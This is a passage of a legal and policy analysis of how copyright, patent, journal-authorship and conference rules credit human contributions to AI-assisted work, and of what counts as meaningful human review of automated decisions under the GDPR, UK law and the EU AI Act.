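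The other difficulty is telling the edits apart from the output. Kashtanova had made another image with both Midjourney and Photoshop, ageing a face and modifying lines and shapes. The Office accepted that substantive edits of this kind could be human authorship, but could not work out which parts came from Photoshop and which from Midjourney. A heavily edited novel has the same problem, because the finished text doesn't show who chose each word.

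Shupe's result still seems harsh. If she restructured sentences throughout the book, many of them probably contained the small amount of creativity that Feist requires. A comparison of ChatGPT's original text with her final version could have supported a narrower claim to the sentences she restructured. Ruth is in a better position because she rewrote one whole passage. If she had scattered the same number of new words over fourteen pages, the firm would have found it much harder to identify her contribution.

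### When an arrangement is creative enough

The editor of an anthology of very old poems may have rights in their selection and order, but not in the poems. Kashtanova qualified for the same kind of protection because, in the Copyright Office's words, the artist had "selected, refined, cropped, positioned, framed, and arranged" the images to tell a story. The Office's replacement certificate covered the text and the arrangement of "text created by the author and artwork generated by artificial intelligence", according to Knowing Machines' *Registration of "Zarya of the Dawn"*.

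The pieces of *A Single Piece of American Cheese* were all parts of one image. Kent Keirsey, chief executive of the AI company Invoke, generated three pictures from a prompt and chose one. He then used inpainting, which regenerates a selected part of an image and leaves the rest unchanged. *Cheese and AI*, by the copyright scholar William Patry (2025), quotes Invoke as saying this was repeated "more than 35 times across a ten minute period". The additions included a third eye, melting cheese, an upper body and internal organs.

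The Office first refused to register the picture, then accepted it on 30 January 2025. The registration excludes the AI-generated elements themselves, so a rival could copy the slice of cheese but not Keirsey's arrangement of everything around it.

Keirsey's company, Invoke, obtained a registration for an image he worked on for ten minutes, while Allen was refused one after writing 624 prompts. Time spent is irrelevant in copyright, and Invoke claimed an arrangement, whereas Allen claimed the whole picture. The Office says in its brief that Allen could probably have registered his own contributions if he had disclaimed the rest.

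ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration* (2025) welcomes the decision but objects to the contrast between "prompts alone" and inpainting, since inpainting also uses prompts. The contrast is still useful because marking a region determines where the change goes, but the objection has some merit. If a person prompted for cheese on top of the head and a third eye in the middle of the forehead, and the system followed the prompt exactly, she would have chosen those positions just as Keirsey did.

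Arranging two or three elements usually doesn't qualify for copyright, because there are only a few ways to order them and most are obvious. In a decision on a design for a vodka brand, the U.S. Copyright Office said that a "mere simplistic arrangement of non-protectable elements" is not creative enough. It cited a court decision that upheld the Office's refusal to register designs made of two linked letter Cs. If Ruth arranged three AI-written sections as background, findings and recommendations, she would be doing what most surveyors do, and the firm could not claim the order as her own work.

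### How the Office finds out about AI use

An examiner cannot tell from a text who wrote it. The Office handles about half a million applications a year and relies on what applicants tell it on the form and in any correspondence. *Examining Copyright* (2024), a history of the examination process, cites a 2010 appeal court opinion that called the decision to grant a certificate "largely perfunctory".

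Kashtanova's application for *Zarya* described a comic book and did not mention AI. Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Partially Allows Registration of Work Having AI Generated Images* reports that the Office registered it and only afterwards learned from the artist's social media posts that the artist had used Midjourney. Allen's application did not mention AI either, but his prize had made the national news. Thaler and Sahni disclosed the use of AI by naming a program as an author.

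If Ruth's firm said nothing about AI, the examiner would probably have no reason to ask, since a report on a balcony is unlikely to make the news. By January 2026, the Office had registered thousands of works made with AI, compared with about a hundred in 2023. These figures include only the AI use the Office knows about, so they don't show how many other applicants kept quiet.

When the Office becomes suspicious, it can ask for prompts, the original output and an explanation, and the answers can expose contradictions. Sahni first sent a 17-page account saying that RAGHAV generated new images and made a contribution "distinct, disparate and independent" from his own. After two refusals, he described RAGHAV as a tool that mechanically applied his instructions, much like photo-editing software. The Office relied on the first account. This check catches applicants who change their story, but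 not those who tell the same false story throughout. Applicants can also refuse to answer, as Allen did when the Office asked for his prompts.

### What a false statement costs

An applicant who has made a mistake can correct it. If the application is still pending, she can ask the Office to add a note for the examiner. If the Office has already registered the work, she can apply for a supplementary registration, which adds the missing disclaimer. The original registration remains on the record with its own date, and a court can decide which date applies.

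Applicants who do not correct the record risk losing the benefits of registration. The Office may cancel a certificate if the application left out essential information, or add a note to clarify what the certificate covers. Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, a court can also disregard the registration in an infringement case, but only if it finds that the applicant knowingly gave the Office inaccurate information and that the Office would have refused registration if it had known the truth.

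*Unicolors v. H&M* (2022) made the first condition harder to prove. The Supreme Court held that an applicant must have been "actually aware of, or willfully blind to" the inaccuracy, and that an honest mistake about the law can excuse it, just as a mistake about the facts can. If Ruth's manager filled in the form sincerely believing that she wrote the whole report, his mistake would not invalidate the registration. But if he suspected that she had used an AI system and avoided asking her, a court might well find him wilfully blind.

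The second condition is hard to apply to mixed works. If the firm claimed all fourteen pages, an opponent could point out that the Office refuses such claims when it knows about the AI material, as it did with Allen. The firm could reply that the Office would have asked for a disclaimer and then registered the introduction. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Register of Copyrights Response Geospatial Technology Associates v US*, written for a court case about a computer program, gives this reply some support. It says that the Office would have tried to resolve the problems with the application if it had known about them, and that the owner could still exclude any unclaimable material. But in *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), which the Office's brief cites, a New Mexico federal court invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude somebody else's material.

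Even then, the firm would lose the registration but keep the copyright in Ruth's introduction. Losing the registration during a lawsuit would be serious, because a US owner needs it to sue. The risk is small for a firm that only wants a certificate to show to clients or frighten off a rival.

### Records that can support a claim

Good records helped persuade the Office to register *American Cheese*. After the first refusal, Invoke sent more evidence, including a time-lapse video of Keirsey making the picture and an explanation of what he had done. Its software had also saved a separate layer for each region he accepted, along with information about the models and settings. Patry thought the changes were slight and concluded that Invoke succeeded because it could demonstrate the choices behind them. He also doubted that many applicants would have the same tools and legal help. Invoke was an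 unusual applicant because it sells the software and used the registration to advertise it.

For a written work, the most useful record is probably the AI system's unedited output. Anyone can compare it with the final text and find every passage that changed. The prompt log is also useful because it shows whether Ruth typed any sentences that the system then reproduced. If she had written a draft before she used the system, a dated copy would show which expression was already hers.

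A comparison of two versions shows what changed, but not who composed the new words. Ruth could have asked a second chatbot to rewrite the introduction and pasted in the result. A detailed edit history might reveal this, because a passage that arrives all at once looks different from one that someone types, deletes and rephrases over half an hour. But the history isn't conclusive either, because she might have pasted in a paragraph she had written elsewhere, or retyped the chatbot's version.

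Records that software made automatically during the work deserve more weight than an account written after a refusal, especially if the claimant could not easily alter them. An examiner should also ask for the whole log, since a claimant who chooses which prompts to hand over can leave out the one that produced the disputed passage.

The registration procedure is good at making applicants specify what they claim. An entry such as "text of introduction" identifies a passage that anyone can compare with the original output, while "Ruth reviewed the report" gives an examiner nothing to test. The procedure is much weaker at establishing that the claim is true. In most cases, the first person with both a strong reason and the legal means to demand the original output will be the defendant in an infringement suit, perhaps years after the Office issued the certificate.

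## How other rules judge the same contribution

Under the US control test, Ruth's firm can claim her introduction and little else. Other rules credit different parts of the same work. To compare them, suppose Ruth wrote a detailed prompt, chose the best of four drafts, spent a day checking the figures on site, rewrote the introduction and approved the report.

### Prompting and choosing in Chinese copyright

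In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court gave far more credit to prompting and choosing than the US test does. The plaintiff, Li, had used Stable Diffusion to make a photorealistic picture of a young woman at dusk, and posted it online as an "AI illustration". Liu, a blogger, illustrated a poem with the picture without Li's permission and without the watermark that identified Li's account.

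Li gave the court a video that re-created the process. Li had downloaded a version of the model made for Asian faces, then typed about two dozen descriptions of what the picture should show, such as reddish-brown plaits, film grain and "golden hour" light, and a much longer list of what it should leave out. Li also set the picture's height, the seed and how closely the model should follow the prompt. After seeing the first picture, Li adjusted the weight of an add-on model, then lowered the seed by one, and finally added descriptions such as "shy" and "cool pose". Each change produced a new picture, and Liu used the fourth.

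The court accepted that the model had drawn essentially all the lines and colours, but held that Li was the author. It credited Li with designing how the woman looked, selecting and ordering the prompts, setting the parameters and choosing the picture that met Li's expectations. Liu had to publish an apology for at least 24 hours and pay 500 yuan (about $70), a tenth of what Li asked for.

The judges rejected the comparison with commissioned art that the U.S. Copyright Office relies on. A commissioned painter has a will of his own and puts his own choices into the picture, but an AI model has no free will and cannot legally be an author. The court therefore saw one person using a tool rather than two possible creators. This explains why the model is not the author, but it does not show that Li is. The U.S. Copyright Office would say that the lines and colours have no author. The Beijing court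 avoided that result partly because it thought copyright should encourage people to create with new tools.

The two authorities also considered different experiments. The U.S. Copyright Office reused the same prompt and got a different picture of a cat. At the hearing in Beijing, Li changed individual prompts and settings and got different pictures, which the court took as a sign that different people would produce different results. Li's experiment shows that the picture depended on Li's inputs, but not that Li decided what those inputs would do, since nobody could have predicted how lowering the seed by one would change the picture.

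The court said that a picture reflects more of the user's personal expression the more the request differs from other people's and the more specifically it describes the elements and composition. It did not promise protection for every prompt. "Draft a safety report on this balcony" would do poorly on both measures. A long prompt that set out the order, emphasis and tone of Ruth's report would have a better chance. But the court could have looked harder at the source of Li's words. Li had copied from a forum all but one group of the terms listing what to leave out of the picture, and the court credited the selection of prompts without treating the copied ones separately.

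In Li's case, a re-creation made after the event was enough evidence because nobody contradicted it. Chinese courts later asked for more. In 2025, courts in Jiangsu province refused to protect Midjourney pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair after the claimant failed to reproduce them or provide records of adjusting and refining them. The Beijing Internet Court itself dismissed a claim over a picture of a jewelled cat pendant because the claimant offered a later simulation in place of original records.

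The newer rulings make Li's generous standard harder to use because only some systems let users re-enter the same seed and settings, as Li did. Users of other systems need records made at the time.

### Japan, Korea and the European Union

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published guidance in 2024 that lists four factors, which the U.S. Copyright Office summarised in its 2025 report:

- the amount and content of the user's instructions;
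- the number of attempts;
- the user's selection from several outputs;
- any later human additions or corrections.

According to the Japanese guidance, neither the number of attempts nor selecting an output counts by itself. Attempts can matter if the user studies each output and revises the instructions in response, which is roughly what Li did. Correcting an output by hand can earn protection, but only for the corrected parts. Ruth's prompt might help her in Japan if it specified enough of the expression, but choosing one of four drafts would add little.

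South Korea's rules are closer to those of the United States. A 2023 guide from the country's culture ministry and copyright commission rules out registration for AI output with no creative human contribution. If a person creatively modifies or arranges the output, the applicant can register that contribution. Ruth's firm could claim her introduction in South Korea on much the same terms as in the United States.

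The European Union has no special test for AI output. Its Court of Justice asks whether a work is the author's own intellectual creation, meaning that it reflects the author's personality through free and creative choices. In *Painer* (2011), a case about a portrait photograph, the court held that a photographer can make such choices in the background, pose, lighting, framing and developing technique. A choice is not free if a technical requirement dictates it. Surveyors who put the load limit in a table because their professional rules require it have made no creative choice, whether or not they used AI.

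In *Mio* (2025), a dispute over furniture, the Court of Justice held that judges must find the creative choices in the object itself. They may consider the designer's intentions, but these are not decisive. A claimant who can describe her vision at length but cannot show her choices in the output would therefore struggle. EU governments seem to take a similar view of AI. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, most of those that answered a 2024 questionnaire thought an output could qualify for copyright only if the human input was significant.

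Evidence has been a problem in Europe too. In 2023 a Prague court rejected a claim to a picture made with the image generator DALL-E. The claimant said he had written the prompt, but his only evidence was his own statement.

### Conceiving an invention

A patent protects an invention, so the wording of a prompt or a report doesn't matter. Suppose Ruth asked the AI system how to strengthen the balcony, and it designed a new kind of bracket. To be the inventor, she must have conceived the bracket. US courts define conception as forming in one's mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal, such as making balconies safer, is not enough. The idea must be clear enough that somebody with ordinary skill could build the bracket without extensive research or experiment.

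The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has applied this to AI in two different ways. Its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) required a human to have contributed significantly to every claim, meaning each numbered statement of what the patent covers. This standard came from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), which courts use to decide whether several people are joint inventors.

Under that guidance, someone who merely recognised the value of an AI output was "not necessarily an inventor", particularly if its usefulness would have been apparent to anyone with ordinary skill. Overseeing the system was not enough either. Approving the bracket would not have made Ruth an inventor, but writing a prompt designed to draw out a particular solution, or significantly changing the design, could have. A successful experiment could also count in some circumstances, because in unpredictable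 fields an inventor may have no definite idea of the invention until she has made it work. Testing the bracket might therefore have helped Ruth's claim to inventorship more than her day of checking would help her claim to copyright.

The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* withdrew all of this in November 2025. The USPTO now reasons that the *Pannu* test is for comparing the contributions of several people, and an AI system is not a person, so the test does not apply to someone working alone with AI. The office treats the system as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database, and applies the ordinary test of conception.

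The new guidance does not mention people who recognise a good output, and the ordinary test leaves it unclear whether they count as inventors. Suppose Ruth knew only that she wanted a stronger balcony, but studied the finished bracket until she understood every part. She now has a complete and definite idea of it and can describe it precisely. The Patent Act defines an inventor as someone who "invented or discovered" the subject matter, and she could argue that she discovered the bracket in the output. The USPTO also accepts that AI systems can "generate ideas" while remaining tools.

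Ruth probably did not conceive the bracket. The USPTO says the tool belongs to the human "who conceived the claimed invention", which assumes that the person's own thinking produced the solution. Ruth had a goal, and the AI system designed a bracket to meet it. If a colleague had explained the same bracket to her, nobody would call her its inventor. But the colleague could apply for a patent and the AI system cannot, so refusing Ruth a patent would mean nobody gets one. A court that disliked that outcome might be tempted to count her understanding as conception.

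The *Pannu* factors still apply to joint inventors. If Ruth had designed the bracket with AI help and her manager had only approved it, the manager would not be an inventor, because he contributed nothing significant to the idea. Examiners may never learn about such arrangements. Under both versions of the guidance, the USPTO generally presumes that the people named in an application are the real inventors.

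### Critical review in medical journals

Medical journals give Ruth's checking more weight. The ICMJE, the editors' committee that bars chatbots from authorship, recommends that journals require every author to meet four criteria:

1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data;
2. drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
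3. final approval of the version to be published;
4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that somebody investigates and resolves questions about its accuracy or integrity.

Suppose Ruth turned her report into a paper on balcony failures. Her measurements could meet the first criterion, and she could meet the second by either writing the text or reviewing it critically. She could therefore be an author without writing any of the text. She would get no US copyright for the same work. The difference makes sense because a byline on a scientific paper gives credit for the research as well as the prose.

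The ICMJE lists approval and accountability as separate requirements for authorship, and meeting both is not enough. A head of department who reads and approves the final draft and promises to answer for it still fails the first criterion if he contributed nothing substantial to the study. The ICMJE also says that general supervision, raising money or proofreading does not by itself make someone an author. Under these rules, someone who claims authorship by saying "I reviewed it and I take responsibility" must also show what she contributed to the research and, if she did not draft the paper, what her review examined.

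The main weakness is that journals largely depend on what authors tell them. An author can tick all four boxes without understanding the paper, and a coauthor who knows this may have no reason to object.

### Explaining the work on video at STOC 2027

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has begun to test understanding directly by requiring a video with every paper submitted to its 2027 meeting. The *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20- to 30-minute talk in which at least one listed author appears on screen and explains the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties the authors had to overcome. Authors may use AI to make the slides or edit the recording, but a human author has to give the talk. The talk cannot introduce new claims or supply a missing proof. If no video arrives by the deadline,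 the organisers treat the paper as withdrawn.

STOC's *Call for Papers* also ended anonymous submission. All listed authors must be human and take full responsibility for the contents, and nobody may be listed on more than five papers. Authors may use AI, but must disclose any use beyond minor improvements to their own text. Under the call, authors were to post each paper on a public preprint server before the deadline, but the committee later wrote that the organisers would publish every submission themselves.

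The STOC committee says in *Explaining the New Policies* that it changed its rules because AI tools have made it much easier for people to write papers that solve an important open problem without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares about it. The committee feared that it would receive too many papers to discuss properly, that more of them would be mediocre, and that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions. It hopes that named authors will stand behind their work, and that public submission will discourage unfinished drafts. Publishing the papers also lets reviewers put them into AI systems without breaching confidentiality. The 99 committee members adopted the rules by vote after what they call "intense debates", and they describe the rules as experiments.

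Events at another conference show why disclosure alone had not seemed enough. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) describes reviewing 42 papers for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference with its own disclosure rule. At least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. Experts scored one of them well after reading its polished opening pages, without noticing that the later proofs had no substance. The people who submitted another paper admitted that they had never read it. They had generated all of it to see whether it could get past human referees, and planned to train their model on the referees' comments. Kretschmer found the disclosure rule so vague that it was almost useless, and says people who broke it were rarely disciplined. He still wants disclosure to be compulsory, but in much more detail.

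STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. STOC's public list shows 1,665. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap and the video, so this total doesn't prove that they failed to deter anyone. Fewer papers may be under review if some authors never sent a video.

In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow supports parts of the policy. He thinks the video will check that at least one author understands the paper and make it slightly harder to submit something generated from a few prompts. But he thinks the cap could hurt students whose supervisor puts his name on many papers, and that public posting might lead some authors to hold work back. He worries most that judging a talk will disadvantage non-native English speakers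 and strengthen reviewers' unconscious biases, so he hopes reviewers will focus on the paper.

The rules only partly address that last concern. The committee describes the paper as the main thing under evaluation, so a fluent talk cannot make up for a bad paper. Production quality does not count, and reviewers need not watch the video. Yet they may reject a paper "solely due to the quality of the talk", without considering its technical merits, so a good paper can be rejected because the talk was halting.

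An author can also pass without understanding much. Fortnow expects viewers to notice when a speaker is reading an AI-written script, but they may not if the speaker is a trained mathematician who has rehearsed. Viewers of a recording can't ask why a step works, as an examiner could in a live interview. Only one author has to appear, so the video is no evidence of what the others understand.

Some theorists want employers to run a stricter version of the same check. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, reports a statement by a group of theory faculty urging hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and to test how thoroughly the candidate understands them. One suggested method is a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the work at a board. Fortnow expects that once disclosures of AI use affect careers, people will word them carefully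 and perhaps misleadingly.

People can know that a proof is correct without understanding it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted at the time that Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, had certified the proof, but that apparently no human had understood it. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

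STOC's video would therefore add little to a certificate like that if the only aim were to catch errors. But the committee's aim is to hold a meeting where researchers can learn from each other. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, gives a broader reason to care who understands a result. Proving a hard theorem used to settle most questions about its significance as well. Now that machines can produce proofs in bulk, he argues, mathematicians have to decide for themselves which results matter and why. Someone who cannot explain a proof is poorly prepared to join that discussion.

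### What each rule is looking for

The table shows how five of these rules treat Ruth's acts, with a bracket or a paper in place of the report where the rule requires it.

| Act | US copyright | *Li v. Liu* | US patents since 2025 | ICMJE | STOC 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a detailed prompt | Not enough by itself | Counts if specific and personal | Counts if it contains the solution she conceived | May count as part of the study's design | No separate credit |
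| Choosing one output | No | Counts alongside other choices | Unclear | Not enough by itself | No separate credit |
| Checking the facts | No | Not at issue | Usually no, though an experiment may complete the idea | Counts as analysis or critical review | Helps if she can then explain the work |
| Editing | Counts for creative changes | Not at issue | Counts if it supplies the inventive idea | Counts as drafting, but proofreading does not | No separate credit |
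| Approving | No | No separate credit | Unclear if she fully understands the output | Required, but not enough | Authors must take responsibility, but also explain the work |

Under copyright and patent rules, authorship or inventorship depends mainly on who determined the result. The rules differ on how far someone can do that through a prompt, but none clearly treats approving the result as enough. Under patent law, the inventor should also be able to describe the invention precisely, which indirectly tests some understanding of it.

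STOC's video and the proposed chalk talk check that someone understands the result, even if a machine produced it. An author could generate a proof with one prompt, study it for two weeks and give an excellent talk. If she disclosed the AI's part, she would pass honestly, even though she had determined none of the proof.

The ICMJE's fourth criterion and STOC's rule on responsibility both require someone to answer for the work, but neither body accepts that promise alone. Medical journals also require a contribution to the research, and STOC requires an explanation. By these standards, Ruth's signature on the load calculation shows at most that she agreed to answer for it. To show that she understood the calculation, her firm would have to let someone ask her how she got from the size of the beams to the load limit.

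## Deciding whether a review counts as oversight in law

There is no general legal standard for human oversight. EU and UK law set conditions for particular kinds of decision, AI system or publication. Most of these don't apply to Ruth's balcony report because it doesn't assess a person. Suppose her firm also uses an AI system to score job applicants. The system gives an applicant called Tom 31 points out of 100 and recommends rejecting him. Ruth glances at the score and presses "Reject". Data protection law and the EU's AI Act are both relevant to this rejection, for different reasons.

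### How a reviewer can take a decision outside Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's introductory text gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

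An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also disclose that it makes automated decisions and give meaningful information about the logic involved.

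These restrictions don't apply if a human takes a real part in the decision, although the rest of the GDPR still does. This gives Ruth's firm a reason to involve her after the score and before the rejection, and a regulator a reason to ask what she does at that stage.

The Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities, addressed human review in guidelines it adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). Under the guidelines, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the system's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated.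 The Working Party also expects organisations to record how far a person is involved and at what stage.

A reviewer must meet all of these conditions. Ruth has authority if she can invite Tom to an interview against the system's recommendation. She is competent if she understands the job and what the score measures. But if she looks only at the score, she has not considered the relevant data, however senior and well trained she is.

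The condition about data may also require Ruth to look beyond what the system used. In guidance published in July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not take into account, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. If Tom's score is low because of a two-year gap in his employment, Ruth might need to read the covering letter in which he explains that he was caring for his father.

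### SCHUFA and decisions made before the reviewer arrives

Human review can also come too late. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase some she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It argued that these were trade secrets and that its business partners made the actual decisions.

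The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan to a consumer with an insufficient score. That finding was decisive because the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person scored.

The Court worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in the law. The agency would have no duty under these rules to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally did not have the information. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person affected invokes it.

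The ruling sets no test for meaningful review, because the Court did not examine what any bank employee had done. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, and the difficult question was whether a score could be a decision. Under the ruling, though, a bank employee's signature does not necessarily take the agency's score outside Article 22.

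The same could be true of recruitment. If Ruth's firm bought Tom's score from an outside company and rejected almost everyone who scored below 40, that company might itself be making automated decisions about applicants. The Court set no percentage for how often a client must follow a score before the score counts as a decision. An auditor would need to compare scores with outcomes and find out whether the client had its own reasons for the decisions that matched the scores.

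### Uber, Ola and the burden of proof

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a company that did have reviewers. Drivers had sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs over algorithms used to manage, fine and dismiss them. Fountain Court (2023), a set of barristers' chambers, calls the three linked judgments the "Robo-Firing case".

Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. It said members of its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the earlier proceedings, reports that two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that internal protocols also required them to analyse facts beyond what the software provided. The lower court had accepted that these reviews were genuine.

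The appeal court, however, held that Uber had failed to show that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber had had no personal contact with the drivers and had not heard their side. The court also could not point to any examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make it permanent. BDK Advokati reports that the court found a breach of Article 22 for three of the four drivers but reached a different result for the other.

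Uber lost this point because it could not prove what its reviewers had done, though the court did not find that they had done nothing. The protocol described what they were supposed to do, and the fact that two employees agreed showed only that both had reached the same result. The court wanted evidence that the review could change what happened to a driver. It did not require every reviewer to interview the person affected, but a conversation would have been an obvious way to test an accusation of fraud.

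Some of Ola's decisions were simpler to classify because there was no review to evaluate. An Amsterdam district court had found in 2021 that Ola's system deducted money from drivers' earnings with no human involved beforehand.

A later case against Uber also depended on an absence of review. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for automatically blocking drivers between 2018 and 2022 and for not informing them properly. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber had suspended accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed some over persistently low ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a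 statement from the French regulator CNIL.

Even the temporary blocks counted as significant, because drivers lost their income from Uber during them. A review a few days later might have restored an account, but the decision to suspend it would still have been made without a human. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber maintains its policies include human reviews, so the dispute may again depend on what the company can prove.

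### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. Ministers can make regulations about which cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

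The Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Ruth's "Reject" button would probably be enough to keep a decision out of that category. Parliament could have used the same wording for everyone else, so its choice of "meaningful" suggests that an opportunity to intervene is not enough on its own for an ordinary organisation.

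A UK organisation that fails the test faces fewer restrictions than one in the EU. It can generally make significant decisions automatically if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules apply if it uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations* quotes the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describing the change in UK law as "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

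The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, lists what a person should do or have for their involvement to be meaningful:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
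- take into account the relevant data and factors.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Building the system or typing in the data does not count either. The review has to come before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved.

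The ICO describes a clocking-in system that reports an employee for repeated lateness. A human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, which the ICO treats as meaningful involvement. The example is a little too easy because it leaves out whether the manager asked why the employee was late or checked that the clock was working. If she only confirmed that the number of late arrivals had reached the limit, she added nothing to the system's calculation. Her decision would be much easier to defend if she had found out about a doctor's appointment and had been free to withhold the warning because of it.

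A review that Tom requests after his rejection is what the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls "human intervention", a safeguard for people who have already been subject to an automated decision. Human involvement, by contrast, has to happen during the decision itself, so even an excellent appeals process doesn't make the original rejection any less automated.

The ICO's consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. An auditor can use the draft to understand the regulator's view, but must apply the statute. The final version has plenty to clarify, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

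### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

Having a human reviewer can exempt a decision from Article 22's restrictions. The AI Act instead requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and assigning a reviewer does not stop a system from being high-risk. The Act lists systems for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk, so it would cover the one that scored Tom.

Article 14 is mainly about the design of the system. The provider, usually the company that develops it, must make sure that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable them to:

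- understand its capacities and limitations, and detect and deal with anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

A provider could meet all these requirements and still sell the system to a firm whose reviewers never use its oversight features. Article 26 therefore puts duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Ruth's firm would have to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It would also have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it presented a serious enough risk. Finally, it would have to keep the automatic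 logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them.

Article 26 does not mention time, but the better reading is that "necessary support" includes enough time to do the job, since Article 14 calls for effective oversight. A firm that gives a trained reviewer 15 seconds per applicant could still argue that it has supplied everything Article 26 lists.

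Neither article generally requires a person to examine each output before it takes effect. In Baum and Laux's terms, the AI Act allows oversight at a switch, where a person can stop the system. To keep a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, however, a reviewer has to work at a gate, considering that decision before it takes effect. If Ruth monitored the scoring system all day, understood it perfectly and was ready to stop it, that could satisfy the AI Act, but every rejection she did not personally consider would still be solely automated under the GDPR.

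The GDPR and the EU AI Act overlap more in what a reviewer needs. The consultation draft of the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) draws on Article 14 of the AI Act to help explain human involvement under the GDPR. A reviewer who cannot interpret or override an output would struggle to meet either law's requirements.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera against a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer must not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt uses in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

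One of the two people can be the person operating the system, and the introductory text to the Act suggests that automatic logs of the separate checks could be enough. Such logs can prove that two people entered a confirmation, but it is harder to establish that their checks were separate, because the second person may have seen the first one's answer and agreed with it. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, distinguishes this kind of sequential check from a parallel one, in which two people judge the same case without knowing each other's conclusions. The parallel method makes it much easier for a deployer to show that each person made their own judgement.

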